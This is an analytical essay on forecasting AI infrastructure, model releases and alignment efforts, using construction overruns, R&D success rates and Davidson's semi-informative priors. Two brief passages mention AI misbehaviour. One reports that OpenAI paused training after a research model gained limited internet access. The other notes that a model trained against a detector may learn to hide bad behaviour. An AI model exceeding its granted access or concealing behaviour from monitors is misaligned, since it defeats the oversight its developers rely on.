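The problem is the electricity supply. The developers first planned two gas-fired power plants on the site, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas (Oracle, 2026). The gas was to come through a 17-mile pipeline, but the state land commissioner has refused the route twice. The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports that the pipeline company moved the pipeline's opening date from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027. In June, before that change, SemiAnalysis judged the August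 date infeasible because the company had told federal regulators that no workable alternative route existed. SemiAnalysis expected no power at the campus before 2029.

*Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reported that, as of October, crews were working on the cooling system, but the developers hadn't begun building the power plant because they were waiting for an air permit. At the end of that month, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reported that neither the state environment department nor the hearing officer would rule on a timeline that it called unrealistic.

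This forecast is for the first day on which the campus draws an average of at least 900 megawatts. I assume that the 2028 target covers this event and means the end of that year, which is generous to the developers and leaves 27 months from the end of September 2026. The closest match in the Hong Kong road figures is projects still in design, because the buildings are under way but the power supply lacks approvals. The schedule uplift for those projects is 22% for a 50% chance of finishing within the extended schedule, and 53% for an 80% chance.

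- 27 × 1.22 is about 33 months, or the end of June 2029.
- 27 × 1.53 is about 41 months, or the end of February 2030.

As a rough check, Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years, counted from October 2025, runs from October 2026 to May 2029, and the early end has already passed. SemiAnalysis forecasts first power in 2029, which suggests that the middle of 2029 may be too early for 900 megawatts.

Trucking in gas could bring the first building online sooner. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle may truck in compressed gas, as it already does at a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. Trucks are unlikely to supply enough gas for a gigawatt. The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day for 2.45 gigawatts, so one gigawatt needs about 160 million. If a large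 trailer holds half a million cubic feet, more than 300 would have to arrive each day.

These dates assume that the campus eventually reaches 900 megawatts. SemiAnalysis says local opposition rarely stops a project with this much money behind it, so a 10% chance that the campus is cancelled or permanently scaled back seems reasonable, though that figure is a judgment. Including it would make the date with even odds a month or two later.

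### The same campus in dollars

The reported cost rise comes from the switch to fuel cells. Telecare Aware, a trade blog, puts the fuel cells at $8 billion, "a few billion more" than the gas plants. Techmeme's *Permit hurdles push up costs for AI data centers*, summarising a report in The Information, also says the change cost billions.

Whether that is a large overrun depends on the budget used for comparison. The $165 billion figure is a poor choice because it is an upper figure that doesn't separate chips from buildings. A forecaster can instead estimate a budget from Epoch AI's typical costs, which are about $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else per gigawatt that the servers use. A site's total power is about 1.3 times what its servers use, so 2.45 gigawatts supports about 1.9 gigawatts of servers, and the buildings and equipment other than computers should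 cost about $26 billion. If the original gas plants would have cost $5 billion, the construction budget was about $31 billion.

The extra $3 billion is then a 60% overrun on the power plant, 10% on construction as a whole and 2% on the headline figure.

The best available reference class for the final cost is the 186 building projects in the 2026 data from Flyvbjerg's group. Their average overrun was 58%, and 28% of them went more than 50% over budget. Applied to the $31 billion budget, these figures give an average final cost of about $49 billion and a 72% chance of finishing at or below $47 billion, in constant prices and excluding chips. The average is the higher of the two because some projects had very large overruns. The budget is itself a reconstruction and could easily be wrong by several billion dollars.

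Oracle's campus in Saline Township, Michigan, suggests that costs can rise much faster. Quartz (2026) reports that the campus's price rose 129%, from $7 billion when the developer announced it in 2025 to $16 billion when financing closed in April 2026. The developer didn't explain the difference, and the later figure may cover a bigger project. Because the rise is measured from an announcement, it should be compared with overruns measured from early-stage estimates, not from budgets at the decision to build.

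### Frontier models that slipped

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, needs a data centre but can be late for reasons that have nothing to do with buildings. Developers usually announce a model on the day they release it, so there are few public dates to check. Some of the dates they did give slipped:

- In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. It never did, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.
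- Elon Musk said in July 2024 that xAI's Grok 3 would arrive at the end of the year. It came out in mid-February 2025, an overrun of about 25%.
- Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still in training, and hadn't released it by the end of the year.
- OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights twice in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests, and released it that August.

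This list can't supply a base rate, because these cases are well known for having gone wrong. A base rate would require every dated promise, including the ones developers kept. The list does show that a company can cancel a project even when it has the money and chips to finish.

Developers can also redefine a model more easily than a building. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's project to build GPT-5, code-named Orion, was behind schedule, and that Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and a different system as GPT-5 in August. Orion therefore counts as a success if the forecast question was whether OpenAI would release it, but not if the question was whether it would become GPT-5.

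The same article put the computing cost of a six-month training run at around half a billion dollars. Calculating an overrun would also require the original budget. An estimate for one run also leaves out the large sums developers spend on experiments and failed runs.

### OpenAI's safety pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

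Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, or 3% of the 29 months between OpenAI's October 2025 livestream and its March 2028 deadline for an automated researcher. The delay was probably smaller, because neither pause stopped everything. A developer can move the idle chips to models the pause doesn't cover, which delays one model and may speed up another. A forecaster therefore needs to know which model the deadline depends on.

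If OpenAI kept losing 25 days every three months until March 2028, the pauses would add up to about five months. Two pauses are far too few to establish a rate. New safeguards may make further pauses rarer, but more capable models could make them longer.

Construction records can't show how often dangerous behaviour will delay AI projects. Builders stop work after accidents, but nothing suggests that AI developers will find dangerous behaviour as often as builders have accidents. The records are a better guide to other delays. Core Scientific, which was fitting out a campus in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave, blamed permits, bad weather and construction problems for missing its dates in 2025, and all of these also delay road projects. It also had to redesign its infrastructure after Nvidia changed the design of its GB200 chips. IT projects often face similar changes, but road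 projects don't. A training run that finishes on time but produces a disappointing model is best compared with other research.

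## Success rates in research and development

To compare an AI project with other research, a forecaster first needs to know how often that research reached its goal. Published success rates in research range from about 3% to over 70%, partly because goals differ in difficulty and partly because people count success at different points.

### Industrial research

The economist Edwin Mansfield and his students collected project records from American companies in the 1960s and 1970s. *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (Mansfield, 1996) reviews that work and treats the chance of economic success as the product of three probabilities: that a project works technically, that the company brings the result to market if it works, and that the product pays off once it is on sale. In his surveys these averaged about 57%, 65% and 74%, so about 57% of projects succeeded technically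 and about 27% succeeded economically.

Some good results went unused. Executives at 18 of the companies thought the number of economically successful projects would have been about 50% higher if the marketing and production departments had done their part.

At one maker of non-prescription medicines, staff estimated each project's chance of technical success when they proposed it. Their estimates for 79 projects averaged 81%, and 76% of the projects succeeded. The average was close, but the estimates did little to identify which projects would fail. Even when the estimates were used as well as possible, about 30% of predictions were wrong, compared with 36% by chance. Staff also overstated the risk of small technical advances and understated the risk of medium and large ones, and these errors roughly cancelled out. The 76% success rate would therefore be a poor base rate for an ambitious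 project.

Ambitious projects also had larger overruns. New chemical drugs at a prescription-drug company took 1.89 times as long as planned, and new products at the non-prescription company took 3.24 times as long. A sample of aircraft and missile projects took only 1.4 times as long but cost 3.2 times the estimate. If the research works, OpenAI's 29-month schedule for an automated researcher would become 41 months (March 2029) at the aircraft and missile rate, or 94 months (August 2033) at the rate for the non-prescription company's new products.

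These records are about fifty years old. The few research executives Mansfield interviewed for the 1996 review thought forecasting had changed little since then, and many thought it had got worse because companies had cut laboratory staff.

### Drug trials

Drug development has the best data on success rates of any research field, because regulators make every company go through similar stages. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, phase 2 trials test whether it works against a disease, and phase 3 trials compare it with alternatives in more patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

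Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced 41,040 company programmes between 2000 and 2015, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme. They put the chance of getting from phase 1 to approval at 13.8%, with large differences between diseases. The last column multiplies the rates for the three stages:

| Disease | Programmes | Phase 1 to 2 | Phase 2 to 3 | Phase 3 to approval | Reported overall | Stages multiplied |
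|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17,368 | 57.6% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Nervous system | 4,924 | 73.2% | 51.9% | 51.1% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Infectious diseases | 3,963 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 75.3% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| Vaccines | 1,869 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 85.4% | 33.4% | 38.2% |
| All | 41,040 | 66.4% | about 49% | 59.0% | 13.8% | about 19% |

The 49% comes from working backwards from the paper's counts. The paper's published figure for all diseases, 58.3%, is the same as its figure for infectious diseases and is inconsistent with the 13.8%.

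The last two columns differ because some programmes were still running when the data ended in October 2015. The reported overall rate is too low because it leaves these programmes out, although those in phase 2 or 3 had already passed at least one stage, while it includes all the programmes that failed early. Multiplying the success rates for each stage counts the stages that unfinished programmes have passed. For a new cancer drug, 6.7% is probably a better starting point than 3.4%, provided that the unfinished programmes go on to do about as well as the others. A count of AI projects that leaves out the ones still running would have the same problem.

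Missing records cause an error in the other direction. An older method that counts only recorded trials gives 6.9% for all diseases on the same data. Wong and colleagues assumed that a drug seen in phase 3 must have passed phase 2, even if no phase 2 trial was recorded. This assumption can only add successes, because failures in unrecorded trials remain uncounted. The same database can thus support any overall rate from about 7% to 19%.

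Industry figures are usually toward the lower end. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* summarises an analysis of 7,455 programmes from 2006 to 2015, which found that 9.6% led to approval. Phase 2 had the lowest success rate of any stage, at 30.7%. For 2011 to 2020, CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* gives 9.1% for biologics, which are drugs made from living organisms, and 5.7% for conventional small molecules. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) argue that biases in the phase-to-phase method affect the familiar 10% benchmark, so they count approvals against phase 1 entries instead.

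IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reported in May that success rates across the industry were holding steady. It also found that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small biotech companies had passed phase 1 in the latest three years, and described this as a possible benefit of AI. Between 2000 and 2015, about 76% of programmes for a drug's main disease passed phase 1 without the help of recent AI, though that figure covers companies of all sizes. Phase 2 is a more important test.

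### High-risk agencies

Projects at two US agencies, DARPA and ARPA-E, look more like attempts to build AGI than most drug trials do. DARPA funds radical military technology, and ARPA-E, which Congress modelled on DARPA, funds radical energy technology. Both have long lists of achievements, but neither has a dependable figure for how often its projects succeed.

GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, tried to find out how many of 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between 2010 and 2014 had passed their technology on to military users (*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, 2015). It couldn't give a reliable figure because DARPA defined and assessed this outcome inconsistently. Even a reliable figure would have been too high as a base rate, because the 150 didn't include programmes that DARPA had started and abandoned.

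Among the Pentagon's less adventurous programmes, those that mostly start from fairly mature technology reported that over 70% of their projects reached users, GAO found. In another programme, GAO counted 22 successes among 44 completed projects. Neither figure is much help in forecasting a project whose basic idea nobody has tested.

For ARPA-E, the simplest available measure of success is whether private investors later fund a project. According to AAU, an association of research universities that supports the agency, 258 of about 1,700 projects (15%) had attracted private investment. The true rate is probably higher, because recent projects have had little time to attract investors and some university projects were never meant to become businesses. Attracting investors also doesn't mean a project will change how people use energy. Grist reports that Natron Energy, a battery company that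 had an ARPA-E grant, planned a $1.4 billion factory but failed to find investors for it and closed in 2025.

How well the agency's projects did also depends on what is compared. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that won grants in 2010. They filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, but were no more likely to survive, be sold or list on a stock market. They could have raised anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital as similar companies, because the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

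The same start-ups look much better when compared with applicants that ARPA-E rejected. An official review, announced in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), makes this comparison and finds that winners had more patents and more follow-on funding. But Goldstein and colleagues found that the rejected companies raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as ordinary energy start-ups with similar histories, so outperforming them is a low standard. The official review also recommended that ARPA-E say more about what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

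Some results take decades to judge. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) notes that magnetic tape and magnetic disks took over forty years to beat printed paper on storage per dollar. DARPA's director at the time told the review committee that there are "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency that seeks transformational innovations. That claim is too strong for forecasting, because a forecaster can at least record whether each project met its own written goal, but it explains why the agencies mostly publish figures on patents and money.

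### Missions with one goal

People who propose an urgent effort on AI often compare it with the Manhattan Project or Apollo. These were state missions, each with one large goal and a lot of money. Later missions in fusion and cancer had similar ambitions:

| Mission | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Late 1942: about $500 million for an atomic bomb | First test in July 1945, at a total cost of about $2 billion |
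| Apollo | 1961: people on the moon by the end of 1969, for $20 billion | July 1969, roughly on budget |
| Human Genome Project | 1990: the human DNA sequence in 15 years, for $3 billion | April 2003, for $2.7 billion |
| National Ignition Facility | A laser building for just over $1 billion, and fusion "ignition" by 2012 | About $3.5 billion; ignition in December 2022 |
| ITER fusion reactor | 2006: first experiments in 2016, for about €5 billion | Unfinished; the 2024 plan has research starting in 2034, at a cost of over €20 billion |
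| War on Cancer | 1971: no official deadline; in the 1980s, a goal of halving the US death rate by 2000 | The rate fell by about 4% between 1980 and 2000 |

Several of these results depend on how success is defined. The Human Genome Project finished early by its own criteria, but about 8% of the genome was still missing until 2022. Ignition meant that the fusion reactions released more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel. The lasers drew roughly a hundred times that much electricity, so ignition would still count as a failure in a forecast about useful power.

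Funding also affects whether projects succeed. A 1976 US plan estimated that a demonstration fusion plant could open between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, but would never open at the lowest budget. Actual funding stayed near or below that level for most of the following decades, so fusion's supporters can fairly say that nobody tested the plan. The mission still counts in a base rate as one that didn't reach its goal, because losing support is an ordinary way for long projects to fail.

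The success rate of ambitious research missions depends heavily on which ones are counted. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project give three successes out of three. Adding fusion power and a cure for cancer makes it three out of five. The list could also include the American nuclear-powered aircraft (abandoned in 1961), the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria (abandoned in 1969), the American supersonic airliner (abandoned in 1971), President Nixon's promise of energy independence by 1980, and the 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. That would make it three out of ten. Even if this list is fair and the missions are independent, there are so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

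The longer list is also biased, since it includes only missions famous enough to come to mind. Adding the eradication of smallpox would give four out of eleven. Any such list overrepresents successes, because people keep citing them as models, whereas failed missions tend to lose their funding, change their names or carry on without a deadline. Fusion, for example, hasn't officially failed, so a count of finished missions would leave it out.

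Large datasets can have the same kind of selection. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives an average success rate of 42% for drug trials, but only for diseases with at least 25 positive trials, which probably excludes diseases in which nearly every trial failed. The rate also counts positive trials, not approved drugs, so it can't replace the figures for whole programmes.

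### What the successful missions had in common

The successful missions mostly started from known science. Enrico Fermi's team produced a controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago less than a month before President Roosevelt approved the full bomb programme in December 1942. The Human Genome Project began with a method for reading DNA that had worked since the 1970s, and needed to make it faster and cheaper. By contrast, when the War on Cancer began, nobody had yet identified a human cancer gene. Fusion is harder to classify, because physicists had understood the reactions for decades and had set them off in hydrogen bombs, but didn't know how to control the hot gas in which the reactions happen. A small version that works is therefore much stronger evidence that a project will succeed than knowing that its goal is physically possible.

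The successful missions also had goals that anyone could check and ways to measure progress toward them. Bomb designers could test whether a bomb exploded, and genome researchers could count the letters they had read each month. Progress against cancer is harder to measure, because cancer is many diseases and a treatment can shrink a tumour without lengthening the patient's life. Better measurements seem to help in drug development. Wong and colleagues found that programmes that used biomarkers (measurable signs such as a gene variant) to choose patients had a 10.3% chance of approval, against 5.5% for the others. Programmes weren't randomly assigned to use biomarkers, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of drugs involved.

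Working on several approaches at once also protected the Manhattan Project. It built plants for both uranium and plutonium, and in 1944 its scientists found that their simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium from reactors. They switched to a more difficult design that they had been studying on the side. Fusion companies are now trying many approaches as well. ARPA-E (2026) counts more than 50 of these companies with $10 billion of private money, up from 12 companies in 2014. This variety should raise the chance that one of them succeeds, but every design still has to confine the fuel and produce electricity at a price that customers will pay.

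This explanation has the weakness of any pattern found in a few famous cases after their outcomes were known. The evidence is strongest for known science, because in both Mansfield's records and the RAND study of chemical plants, projects with newer technology did worse than their planners expected.

On this evidence, the effort to build an automated AI researcher seems more likely to succeed than the effort to cure cancer did in 1971. Developers have a working method and can measure progress, as OpenAI does with its research tasks. Several rich companies are trying, and there is clearly demand for the technology. GAO found such demand to be one of the two most important factors in DARPA's successes. But no theory predicts how much more capable a system must become before it can carry out month-long projects on its own, and the companies use similar methods, so one obstacle could stop them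 all. A reasonable starting estimate seems to be somewhat above the three in ten from the longer list of missions, with a wide range around it.

Alignment looks worse on the same comparison, because nobody can yet test a method on the much smarter systems it is meant for. Psychiatric drugs may be a useful parallel, because animals are a poor guide to human mental illness and doctors rely largely on what patients say and do. In the 2006 to 2015 data, 24% of psychiatric drugs got through phase 2, the lowest rate of 14 disease areas, and 6.2% won approval. Alignment researchers have at least one advantage over psychiatrists, because they can copy a model and inspect its internal workings.

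### Multiplying the stages of an alignment programme

A common way to estimate the chance that a long project will succeed is to list its stages and multiply their probabilities. Suppose a programme like Superalignment succeeds only if it finds a method that works on today's models, the method carries over to much more capable models, and developers adopt it. A forecaster with no strong opinion gives each stage 50% and gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

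This calculation is correct only if each 50% is the chance of passing that stage *given that the programme has passed the earlier ones*. The drug rates meet this condition because normally only drugs that passed phase 1 enter phase 2. Guesses often don't, because people tend to think about each stage separately.

Suppose that the forecaster's 50% is really an average of two possibilities. Either alignment is fairly easy and each stage has an 80% chance, or it is hard and each has a 20% chance, and the forecaster thinks these are equally likely. The chance of passing all three stages is then

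0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26,

which is about twice the first answer. Success at one stage is evidence that the problem is easy. Once a method works on today's models, the chance that alignment is easy rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the method carries over rises from 50% to 68%. After it carries over, the chance of adoption rises to about 76%. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76 gives 26% again.

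Treating stages as independent can also make the estimate too high. If researchers keep changing a model until their detector stops finding bad behaviour, they may have trained the model to hide it, and passing the test would then be a bad sign for later stages. Trying many methods has a similar effect. Suppose a programme tries ten methods, only one of which works, and each of the other nine has a 20% chance of passing the test by luck. On average, 1.8 useless methods will pass along with the good one, so a method that passes has only about a one in three chance of working.

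The estimate also depends on the number of stages. Splitting a project into ten steps with an 80% chance each gives an 11% chance of success, and with enough steps any project can be made to look hopeless. Long lists also tend to leave out second attempts. If the programme in the example had a fallback with a 10% chance of working after the main method failed, its chance of success would rise from 26% to 33% (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.1).

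The estimate depends heavily on the chance of carrying over, which is also the stage with the least direct evidence. If that chance were 31%, like the industry rate for phase 2, instead of 68%, the estimate would fall from 26% to about 12%. All of these figures are for succeeding eventually, so Superalignment's chance of succeeding within its four years would have been lower.

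## Turning a base rate into a probability by a date

A 26% chance that an alignment programme eventually succeeds does not indicate whether success would take four years or forty. To estimate the probability of success by a given date, a forecaster needs the chance of success in each year of trying. For common events, this is the number of successes divided by the number of years. For a goal that nobody has reached, the same calculation gives zero, which would imply that nobody will ever reach it.

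### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on the mirror image of this problem. Suppose that someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on every day so far. Simple division makes tomorrow's sunrise certain, even after only three days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first day every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

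(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before dividing. After three sunrises, the answer is 4/5.

The rule also gives an answer when every trial has failed. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI research, as a failed trial. By the end of 2020 there were 64, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance in 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance of reaching the end of 2036 without AGI was

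65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That left a chance of about 20% that AGI would arrive by 2036.

Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956 with no trials on record, implies a 50% chance of AGI within a year of the Dartmouth workshop and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research rarely moves that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

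### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson's solution was to replace the 1/2 with a number based on how hard similar goals have been. He calls this number the first-trial probability, *f*. It is the assumed chance that researchers reach the goal in the first year of serious effort. A prior is a probability that someone holds before seeing the evidence, and Davidson calls his "semi-informative" because it draws on the history of research but on nothing about how AI works. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

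1 / (*n* + 1/*f*).

If *f* is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. If *f* is 1/300, Davidson's central choice, the record starts with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Seventy years will have failed by the end of 2026, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/(70 + 300), or 1/370. The chance over the ten years to the end of 2036 is

1 − (369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379) = 10/379, or about 2.6%.

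Other values of *f* give these results:

| First-trial probability | Chance within the first 100 years of trying | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Someone who starts with an annual chance of 1/2 has to cut it to 1/72 after 70 failures, but someone who starts at 1/300 only has to cut it to 1/370. A long run of failures is weak evidence against success next year if quick success was always unlikely. In this model, a very low forecast for AGI therefore has to come from a very low *f*, not from the fact that researchers have been trying since 1956.

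The forecaster can also adjust the number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose *f* is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The annual chance falls to 1/150 with one imaginary success, to 1/105 with ten, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought 1/600 far too pessimistic, because 50 failures aren't surprising when the annual chance is 1/100. He preferred values between a half and one, and using a half lowers the 2.6% to about 2.2%.

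### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimated *f* from the four reference classes that gave his limits on the chance of AGI by 2036:

| Reference class | Reasoning | Implied *f* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field | Such a goal deserves at least a 5% chance within 50 years | At least about 1/1000 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | AGI can't be more likely than the arrival of any technology of this kind | At most about 1/100 | Some |
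| Other high-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | A high *f* for all of them would predict too many breakthroughs | At most about 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solved them at a measurable rate | About 1/170 | Least |

The second row needs an extra assumption. Davidson counted only two transformations of this size, the farming and industrial revolutions, and two in 10,000 years would give a probability of 1/5000 a year. He also assumed that a transformation is more likely in years when technology is improving quickly, which raised the estimate for 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40.

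Davidson combined the classes without a formula. The achievements in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* took 78 years on average, which suggests an *f* between 1/100 and 1/50. Dividing 1/100 by three, to allow for failed efforts missing from the list, gives the central value of 1/300. That value depends mostly on a handpicked list of successes and a guessed correction, since the two upper limits only rule out high values. Davidson preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and said that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

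Readers can easily confuse *f* with the model's forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise helpful visual guide, gives Davidson's best guess for *f* as 4%, but that is his calendar-year estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. If *f* were 4%, or 1/25, the chance by 2036 would be 15%.

### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial ignores how many people are working on the problem, so Davidson also tried counting trials by the growth in research. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* explains a simplified version in which a year counts as one trial if the number of researchers grows by about 4%, the typical rate for American research since 1930. For AI, Davidson preferred an estimate of 11% annual growth, based on the number of published papers, which gives about 2.5 trials a year.

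On that count, the 64 years to 2020 contained about 160 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 would contain another 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 was therefore 40 / (160 + 299 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. It is higher because the extra future attempts raise the forecast by more than the extra past failures lower it.

A trial here is a percentage increase in total researcher-years, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. This allows for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. If every researcher-year counted as a separate trial, the field's exponential growth would concentrate the probability in a narrow band of dates, which Davidson thought no one could justify.

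For computing power, he used an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. He concluded that a 1% increase in research was worth about a 5% increase in computation, so a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system counts as one trial.

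Training GPT-3 in 2020 took nearly 10^18 times as much computation as a dollar bought in 1956, which counts as about 220 failed trials. If the largest training run costs $1 billion by 2036 and computing becomes 100 times cheaper, that adds another 55 trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 55 / (220 + 299 + 55), or just under 10%. Davidson raised his central estimate to 15% after also considering how much computation a human brain does in 30 years and how much computation evolution needed to produce a human brain.

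His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined central estimate includes a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. The central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. Davidson also calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would be left rather than because of the five more years without AGI.

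### Is a year a trial?

A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* called any conclusion from the model "worthless". The commenter argued that attempts at an invention have little or no chance of success until the prerequisites are in place, when success becomes almost inevitable. If so, a constant annual chance is too high at the start and too low at the end.

Another commenter gave Thomas Edison's light bulb as an example of constant odds. Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments, and each had about the same chance of working. The critic answered that Edison's search was only the last stage of the invention. Inventors in ancient Greece wouldn't have produced a light bulb even in hundreds of years, and by Edison's time there were already dozens of working designs, the first patented about 40 years before his. Constant odds might describe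 his few years of testing, but not the whole effort to make a light bulb.

The critic is right about the history, but the objection weakens the forecast only if the forecaster knows how far along the field is. Davidson simulated AGI development as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, each of unknown difficulty. The annual chance of success started near zero and climbed. After about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the simple model's figure, if both models gave the same chance of success for the first 100 years. The models roughly agree because the stepwise model doesn't specify how many steps are left, and there might be only one.

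That defence fails once a forecaster has good reason to think several parts are missing. If three independent parts remain, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of completing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the field is instead close to the threshold, the chance is far higher than the simple model's estimate. Both adjustments use information about the state of AI, which Davidson deliberately excluded.

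### The start date and the choice of *f*

Moving the start date matters less than one might expect. With *f* at 1/300, Davidson's 4.2% chance by 2036 becomes 4.8% if the count starts in 2000, around the time when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance to 0.2%. Davidson objected that this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to one in the 1960s. When he weighted years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rose to about 3%. A late start matters more when *f* is high. With *f* at 1/100, starting in 2000 raises the chance from 8.9% to 12%.

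The choice of *f* is a more serious weakness. Davidson thought values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify, but the values in between give a probability of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 0.5% to 12%. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal maths papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with others that make readers dig for them. Davidson's published version does list its main inputs in one table near the beginning, and he made an online tool where people could enter their own. Readers can therefore see what he assumed, but the choice of *f* still depends on judgment.

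Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible weakens the case for high values of *f*. Suppose that a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible. If *f* is 1/100, 64 years of failure raise the chance that it is impossible to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. If *f* is 1/10, the same failures raise the chance that it is impossible to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. The higher value of *f* gives a slightly lower chance by 2036 because 64 years of failure would be so surprising if *f* were that high that impossibility becomes the better explanation. Davidson saw this as a strong reason to prefer values of *f* below 1/20.

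The method is also too coarse to separate similar goals. Davidson admits that the judgments behind *f* might not change if the definition made AGI slightly easier or harder to achieve. He suggests testing the approach on a list of things that people in 1920 expected to matter in the coming century, but leaves that for future work.

### Mathematics in 2026

Davidson gave mathematical conjectures the least weight of his reference classes, but they had the best data and have since provided a test. He cites AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, which found that an open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year. At that rate, a conjecture has a 6% chance of being settled within a decade, and half are still open after about 118 years.

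Early in 2026, there was little sign that this rate was about to change. According to Nature, the First Proof test used ten questions whose answers hadn't been published, so that AI models couldn't have seen them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that AI had at least partly solved as many as eight, but human mathematicians had already solved all ten. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described some of AI's new results as good enough for professional journals, but none as a "world-beating breakthrough".

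In mid-May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to The Washington Post. The conjecture concerned how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Kucharski explains in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* that Erdős thought even the best arrangement would give only slightly more such pairs than points, but the model found arrangements with far more.

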